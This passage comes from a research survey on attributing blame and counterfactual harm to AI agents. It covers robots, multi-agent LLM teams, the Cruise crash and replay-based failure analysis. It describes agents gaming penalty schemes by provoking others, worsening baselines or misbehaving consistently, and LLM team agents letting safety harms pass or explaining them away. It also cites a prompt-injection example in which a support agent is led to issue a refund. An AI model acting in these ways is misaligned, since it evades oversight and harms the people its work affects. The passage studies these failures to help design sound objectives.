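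An agent can also shift blame by provoking others. If an objective exempts collisions in which a cyclist broke a rule, a robot that creeps across a junction until impatient cyclists swerve onto the pavement is not penalized for the collisions that follow. The collisions do count against the robot if the comparison includes how cyclists would have responded to a robot that crossed normally, because they would have stayed on the road. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing multi-agent systems, applies the Halpern-Pearl test to the blame itself. It tests whether a group's departures from expected conduct caused another agent's action to become decisive, and grades the group's responsibility for this.

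An agent can also shift blame by influencing what its partners learn. Suppose it takes two robots to hold a rolling load. Robot 2 grabs it every time, but robot 1 stands by, and the load hits a wall, causing a loss of 1. Robot 1 could have prevented the loss by helping, so its blame by marginal contribution is 1. If robot 2 learns that grabbing is useless and gives up, robot 1 can no longer prevent the loss alone, so its blame falls to 0 even though the load still hits the wall. Marginal contribution is performance-monotonic, but that prevents this shift only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A designer could calculate robot 1's blame using a partner that trained separately and doesn't adapt to robot 1.

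### Making the baseline worse

Harm relative to a baseline also falls if the baseline gets worse. Suppose the default policy is hard braking, and the robot can save time worth 1 by squeezing past a market stall, causing damage of 2. Braking normally harms nobody, so the 2 counts against the robot and the shortcut isn't worthwhile. But if the robot first pulls in front of a van that is following too closely, hard braking would cause a rear-end collision with a harm of 3. Damaging the stall now does less harm than the default, so it counts as harmless, and the robot gains 1.

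If the comparison starts before the robot pulled in front of the van, the robot is again charged with a harm of 2. The designer could also compare the robot with the least harmful of several defaults, such as braking and steering toward the curb, because the robot would find it harder to make all of them more harmful at once.

Baselines that come from records have the same weakness. Suppose the designer spends a month measuring how many collisions other people cause around the robot, then adds that number to the robot's limit for the year. If the robot's objective covers the whole year, the robot can gain by provoking collisions during that month to raise its limit. The designer can prevent this form of interference by measuring collisions on similar streets where the robot doesn't drive.

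### People who delegate an unfair choice

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people delegate to avoid blame. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, giving each player 5, or unfairly, giving A and B 9 each and the other two players, the receivers, 1 each. In some versions, A could leave the choice to B. In some versions, one of the receivers could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

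Players who made the unfair choice themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. If they delegated the choice to another player, B, and B chose unfairly, they lost only 1.31 points, while B lost 3.96. Delegation rose from 17% when nobody could punish to 56% when a receiver could.

Delegating reduced A's expected punishment by more than it reduced the expected harm. About 40% of the Bs chose unfairly, so delegating cut the receivers' expected loss by 60% compared with A choosing unfairly. A's expected punishment fell by 84%, from 4.27 to 0.4 × 1.31 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.67. A also earned the most by delegating, an average of 5.93, compared with 4.80 for the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one.

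With punishment, the unfair division happened in 39% of groups where A could delegate and 38% of groups where A couldn't. The option to delegate changed who was punished without noticeably changing how often the receivers got the unfair division. With only 36 and 32 groups, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

Bartling and Fischbacher also let A delegate to a die that chose unfairly 40% of the time. A lost 2.98 points when the die chose unfairly, compared with 4.64 when A made the unfair choice directly, so people accepted chance as a partial excuse. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and the receivers didn't start punishing it more. The players seem to have learned which choice earned them the most, given how the receivers informally assigned blame. A designer would fear the same from a learning agent.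 But these were people playing for small sums, and they may have been avoiding guilt as well as punishment.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Teams of AI agents can neglect a harm even when no penalty gives them a reason to. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that, across 12 tasks, such teams met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

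In one task, Anthropic's Claude models had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could meet both. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders, all using the same model.

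The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's gap on one task doesn't reliably predict its gap on another.

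Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that an agent in a team lets through a harm it would have stopped if working alone. Teams tested the complete program less often than agents working alone, found fewer harmful results, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Some agents treated a problem as another agent's job or explained it away. The gap averaged 24 points across the models and shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

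This analysis is correlational, and the AI model that labeled the agents' behavior knew how each run had turned out. The evidence from the news task is weaker because these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from one company.

The sepsis gap remained when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and it also remained when the agents reviewed one another's work. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a single safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. This suggests that a designer who divides penalties should make sure that, for each foreseeable harm, at least one agent has both the duty and the power to prevent it.

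The agents in these teams weren't trained on attributed penalties, so their behavior isn't evidence that such penalties teach blame shifting. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), which is closer to attribution, agents divided credit or blame with a partner after each round of a risky task. The paper reports that they took more responsibility when their own choice had been the riskier one, much as people do, and showed less egocentric bias than people. But this measures how agents describe responsibility, and an agent could describe it fairly while still acting to avoid it.

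### Direct tests

There is little direct evidence on whether attributed penalties lead learning agents to shift blame. In the maze, slugs found such a strategy automatically, without anyone intending it, but slugs calculates its strategies from a specification and doesn't learn from penalties.

Alcaraz's experiments are closer because they use reinforcement learning. They cover six small decision problems, including the tram, an obstacle on a road and a household that buys electricity. The policy that earned the most reward behaved correctly in only one. The simplest version of the repair behaved correctly in four, and the most elaborate in all six. Alcaraz designed the problems and decided what counted as correct, so these scores show that the method works as intended, but not that it would work on a real tram.

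The failures of the reward-maximizing policy are also weak evidence about blame shifting, because nothing penalized it for violations. In three of the problems it broke the rule outright. It created its own exception only in one version of the tram problem, by waiting until it was late. A penalty for outright violations might make such exceptions more attractive, but the comparison doesn't include an agent with only that penalty.

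Researchers could test for blame shifting directly by training the same tram under two rules, one that penalizes all speeding and one that excuses speeding when the tram is late. If the tram learns to shift blame under the second rule, it should leave stops late more often, and its total speeding should rise while its penalized speeding stays low.

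## Tracing a violation to its cause from the record of a run

An experiment like the one with the tram requires many training runs. An investigator often has only one run, the one that went wrong, and a log of it. The log shows what happened and in what order, but not what would have happened if one of those events had been different. To find out, the investigator has to apply the three-step counterfactual from the first section to each possible cause:

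1. State exactly which harm needs explaining, and separate harms that happened at different moments.
2. List everything that might have caused it. This includes each agent's decisions, but also failed sensors, lost messages, ice and wrong instructions.
3. Go back to the moment of each candidate and change only that candidate, for instance by substituting a default action or restoring a lost message.
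4. Run the system forward from there many times, with the other agents free to respond, and count how often the harm happens.
5. Compare this frequency with the frequency when nothing changes. Then change candidates in pairs, because a joint or backup cause may have no effect on its own.
6. Report the range of answers that the replays support, and what the log can't settle.

The estimate can be imprecise when there are few replays. If the harm happens in 6 of 20 replays, a standard 95% interval for its true frequency runs from 15% to 52%. If it happens in 60 of 200, the interval narrows to 24% to 37%.

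### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath. It traveled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour during this maneuver, according to the October 24 order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

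According to Cruise's November 2023 recall report to the federal road safety regulator, the car moved because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and so commanded it to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was.

The log covers three separate harms, and the parties could have prevented different ones:

| Stage | What could have prevented it | Driverless car's part |
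|---|---|---|
| The human-driven car hits her | Its driver braking in time, or her not crossing then | None |
| The driverless car hits her | Preventing the first impact, or perhaps the driverless car slowing earlier | Depends on where the comparison starts |
| The driverless car drags her | Preventing either impact, or the driverless car staying still | All the injury that the dragging added |

By the but-for test, the human driver caused all three stages, because without the first impact the woman would not have been in the driverless car's lane. The driverless car's decision to pull over caused only the last stage, the dragging. An objective that counted collisions would not register this decision, because the car had already hit her. To count the dragging, the constraint has to measure injury or forbid the car from moving after it hits a person.

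The counterfactual is strongest for the dragging. The car had stopped, so the investigator only has to change one classification and replay a few seconds. Cruise told the regulator that, with updated software, its cars would stay still in a similar crash. Comparing the car with a competent human driver gives the same result. Exponent, an engineering firm that worked on an outside review for Cruise, concluded that an attentive driver would have known that something had hit the car and would have stopped to investigate.

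The second impact is harder to judge. If the comparison starts when she entered the driverless car's lane, the car had very little time to react. If it starts when she was still in the crosswalk ahead, a more cautious driver might already have slowed down. The Waymo crash in Santa Monica raised the same dispute about the starting point.

Neither the suspension order nor the recall report divides her injuries among the stages. Dividing them would take medical evidence, and some injuries might fit more than one stage. In that case, an investigator could give only a range for the harm to count against the driverless car, from only the injuries that the dragging must have caused to all those it could have caused.

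The case also shows why an investigator should work from original data instead of a summary. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### Three types of road accident

*Who is Responsible?* automates part of this procedure for crashes that an investigator can model. The researchers re-created three types of accident from US road-safety data in CARLA, a driving simulator. They divided each road into squares about the length of a car and gave each vehicle at most four actions: go straight, go forward to the left, go forward to the right, or stop.

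The method replays each recorded moment once for every possible group of agents. In each replay, the group acts as safely as it can while the other agents repeat their recorded actions, and everyone is assumed to cooperate from then on. The method adds up the resulting crash probabilities over all moments, uses Shapley values to divide the total among the agents, and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

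| Accident | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
| A car makes a U-turn and collides with a motorcycle, with a third vehicle nearby | Turning car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 |
| A car leaving a gas station merges into a truck's lane and hits the truck | Merging car 1, truck 0 |

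The equal split in the U-turn accident means that either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented the collision by stopping. Who had the right of way doesn't affect the split. The truck scored 0 because the researchers modeled it as having no alternative to continuing in its lane. If it could have braked in time, its share might have been higher.

Because the simulated vehicles always moved as intended, the shares depend only on the moment when the crash became unavoidable even with full cooperation. An earlier mistake that others could still have made up for does not affect the shares. Rescaling also leaves no share for chance, unlike the calculation for the snowy junction, which assigned 0.12 to the ice.

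The method treats a violation as final, so in the Cruise case it would stop at the first impact. An investigator would have to analyze each stage as a separate accident. The researchers leave chains of collisions to future work.

### The earliest decisive error

Software developers face the same problem with teams of language-model agents, which exchange messages and use tools such as web browsers. A run may contain a hundred steps, and the effects of a mistake can appear many steps later. The studies below mostly concern failed tasks, such as wrong answers, rather than safety violations, but the causal question is the same.

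Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest is labeled as the cause. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The best automated method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the step where the decisive error occurred was right in 14.2%.

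The earliest decisive error may not be the only cause. Suppose a mapping agent gives the delivery robot an outdated map at step 3, the robot's planner ignores a "road closed" sign at step 9, and the robot falls into a trench. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the fall. If the designer penalizes only the earliest error, the penalty won't train the planner to obey signs.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) instead defines the cause as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Under this definition, an agent that misses an error it was supposed to check for is responsible for the failure. If the planner's job was to watch for closed roads, the planner would be responsible and the mapping agent would receive no penalty. For training, penalizing agents by their marginal contribution to the failure seems better than using either definition, because both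 agents would receive a penalty.

The definition used for Who&When also assumes that the later steps become correct once the mistake is corrected, but the actual agents might have made another mistake and failed anyway. A decisive error therefore shows where success was possible, but not how much correcting it would have reduced the failure rate.

### When experts disagree

In the example of the outdated map, both attributions are defensible. Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts disagree about such attributions in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts independently marked the steps they thought had caused failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

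Some of these differences arise because analysts disagree about how the agents should have worked. One analyst may expect a team to search the web first, while another thinks writing code was a reasonable start. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer had to satisfy a condition about a five-minute walk. The coordinating agent noted the condition, but the agent that searched the web overlooked it. It is unclear whether the coordinator should have given better instructions or the searcher should have followed them more carefully.

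If a designer trains on one expert's labels, the agents partly learn that expert's preferred way of working. The designer could instead weight each penalty by the share of experts who marked the step, so a step marked by one of three would receive a third of the penalty. This reduces any one expert's influence, but agreement doesn't prove causation, because all three experts could mistake a symptom for the cause. Replays can help identify the cause, but they can't determine what the coordinator owed the searcher. The designer should choose that baseline before training.

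### Judging a log without replaying it

Newer methods do much better on Who&When than the 2025 methods. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error spreads from step to step and look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The table gives the accuracies they report. The hand-crafted system has longer logs, with up to 130 steps.

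| Method | Hand-crafted system: agent (%) | Step (%) | Generated systems: agent (%) | Step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.00 | 4.20 | 29.10 | 19.10 |
| Reading the whole log at once (2025) | 48.28 | 5.17 | 59.52 | 15.87 |
| Reading one step at a time (2025) | 34.30 | 6.90 | 28.30 | 17.80 |
| Causal graph of the log (2026) | 72.41 | 29.31 | 68.80 | 45.60 |
| Error propagation and loops (2026) | 74.14 | 32.76 | 66.67 | 50.00 |

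Wang and colleagues, who use the causal graph, report a higher step accuracy of 52.00% on the generated systems. On the hand-crafted system, the two newest methods differ by only two logs out of 58, so their order could easily be chance. Over the whole benchmark, the method of Liao and colleagues finds the annotated step about 45% of the time. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so this result isn't a limit on what current models can do.

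Some apparent errors may also be reasonable alternatives. A study by In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked steps by the number of experts who had marked them. On automatically generated systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for random ranking.

But in the final stage of Liao and colleagues' method, a model only judges whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. The method doesn't rerun the system with the step corrected. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on judgment without a rerun, with one model proposing a cause and several others reviewing it. Their agreement can make the answer more stable, but it doesn't test whether the failure would have happened without the proposed cause.

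Chen and colleagues compared fuller logs with replays on 220 failures. Given only what the agents had written, a model found the step that caused the failure in 17% of cases. Adding the instructions and information that each agent had received raised this to 30.3%, and rerunning the system to check the most likely steps raised it to 33.3%. Recording each agent's inputs helped much more than replaying did, although the replays only tested candidates that a model had already proposed. Investigators also need the inputs to assign blame, because otherwise they can't tell what information an agent had.

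Random errors in a judge's attributions slow training but tend to average out, whereas systematic errors don't. Xia and colleagues found that the judges were most often wrong about agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, where mistakes from earlier steps first become visible. These agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so the judges were not simply biased against them. Still, a checker penalized whenever it reveals another agent's mistake could learn to check less.

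These attributions are safer as a guide to repairs than as a basis for penalties on each run. Even in 2025, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in the hand-crafted system, despite their low accuracy on single runs. A developer could use totals across runs to decide which agent to examine first. In the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) want agent teams to use diagnoses to improve themselves. A systematic error in attribution would then affect the agents' later behavior.

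### Resampling a step

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) runs the counterfactual. In the main example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs at the tool call, one step after the agent decides to issue the refund.

To test a step, the software keeps all earlier steps as recorded, asks the same model to choose that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how much less often the bad outcome happens. But every replay also redraws all the later steps. Suppose a run has three steps, and the outcome is bad exactly when the second goes wrong, which happens 40% of the time. These are the results of redrawing each step after a bad run:

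| Step redrawn | Bad outcomes (%) | Apparent effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |

The first step seems as important as the second only because replaying from the first step also reruns the second, which may then go right. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the second.

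This rule can't divide responsibility between steps that cause harm together, so the software also estimates Shapley values. In one test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for a third, unrelated step. They added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Testing one step at a time would then give effects of 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to 1.61 instead of 0.91.

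Both tests used small artificial models with known causes, so they show that the calculations work but not how accurate the method is on real failures. Shah uses simulated tools, but replaying real ones would be a problem because each replay might issue another refund.

Chance also affects the replays. Models that run on a provider's shared servers can give different answers to identical inputs, and Xia and colleagues point out that changing one step alters the later messages and tool results. Two sets of replays can therefore identify different steps as the cause. If a designer turned each result directly into a penalty, the agent would be penalized partly for chance. Running more replays reduces this problem. Using the same random draws in both versions of a run would also help, but Shah notes that this is hard when the agents' conversations diverge.

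Resampling also compares the agent with itself, which is a more serious problem for training. If the agent gives in to the planted instruction 99% of the time, there is about an 82% chance that all 20 replays will end in a refund, and the decision will seem to have no effect. If it always gives in, no number of replays will reveal an effect. An agent trained on these scores could lower its penalty by misbehaving more consistently. CARGO's reference policy had the same flaw. The software can also force a particular action, so a designer can avoid the problem by replacing the agent's choice with a safe default.

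### Lost messages and other outside faults

Shah's attribution scores cover only the agent's own steps, although the software also lets an investigator replace what a tool returned. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) shows how leaving out other possible causes can mislead an investigator. In its opening example, an agent handles a delayed payment. The payment has gone through, but the confirmation message is lost. The agent checks twice, sees no confirmation and closes the case, so the customer pays and never receives the goods. An investigator who can change only the agent's steps will conclude that the agent should have shipped the order, even though it had no evidence of payment.

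Sharma built 545 test cases with known causes in a simulated payment system. Delayed, lost, duplicated or reordered messages caused the loss in 365 cases, and the agent caused it in the other 180. Each case also contained harmless faults as distractors. The simulation has no hidden randomness, so restoring one message and replaying the case shows exactly what that message changed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method ranked a true cause first.

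| Method | One fault | Two faults that do harm only together | Two faults, each sufficient | Agent | Replays per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the agent's steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 280.1 |

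The agent-only method blamed the agent for $114,383.40 of losses that message faults had caused. As Sharma acknowledges, its zeros follow from its design, because it cannot name a message as the cause. It is also a simplified stand-in for methods like Causal Agent Replay, so its results don't test those methods. The column for two sufficient faults is more informative. In those cases, repairing either message alone changes nothing, so an investigator has to try repairs in combination.

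Finding the smallest set of repairs identifies what to fix with the fewest replays. Computing Shapley values takes over a hundred times as many, but it also shows how much of the loss to assign to each message. In one case with a loss of $28, the Shapley values were $14 each for a lost confirmation and a reordered bank message, because repairing either one would have prevented the loss.

To separate the agent's part from the infrastructure's, Sharma splits the loss L into three terms. Let π be the agent's policy, π* the best policy that uses no privileged information, w the actual world and w₀ the same world with every message repaired. Then

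L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀).

The terms are the effect of the faults, the effect of the agent's policy, and the loss that remains even with the best policy and no faults. They always add up to the actual loss, but they can be negative. Under one policy, the agent shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and the faults reduced its losses by about 6% on balance because a missing message sometimes stopped it from making a mistake. A penalty based on actual losses would be lower for that agent because of this luck.

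Training an agent on the middle term alone, which leaves out the effect of the faults, would penalize it too little for losses it could have avoided. One policy, which alternates between reasoning and acting, lost an average of $134.15 per case, split into about $80 from faults, $23 from the policy and $31 from the remainder. The strongest policy in the benchmark lost only $31.37 on average with the same faults present. The weaker policy could therefore have avoided about $103 of its average loss by coping better with missing messages, and a penalty of $23 would do little to train it to do so.

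For training, the designer should compare the agent's policy π with the best policy π* in the world with the faults, using L(π, w) − L(π*, w). This difference is close to counterfactual harm with the best policy as the default, and it doesn't count losses that no policy could have avoided against the agent. Sharma tested only fixed programs in one simulated payment system, so these amounts don't show how large the difference would be for language-model agents.
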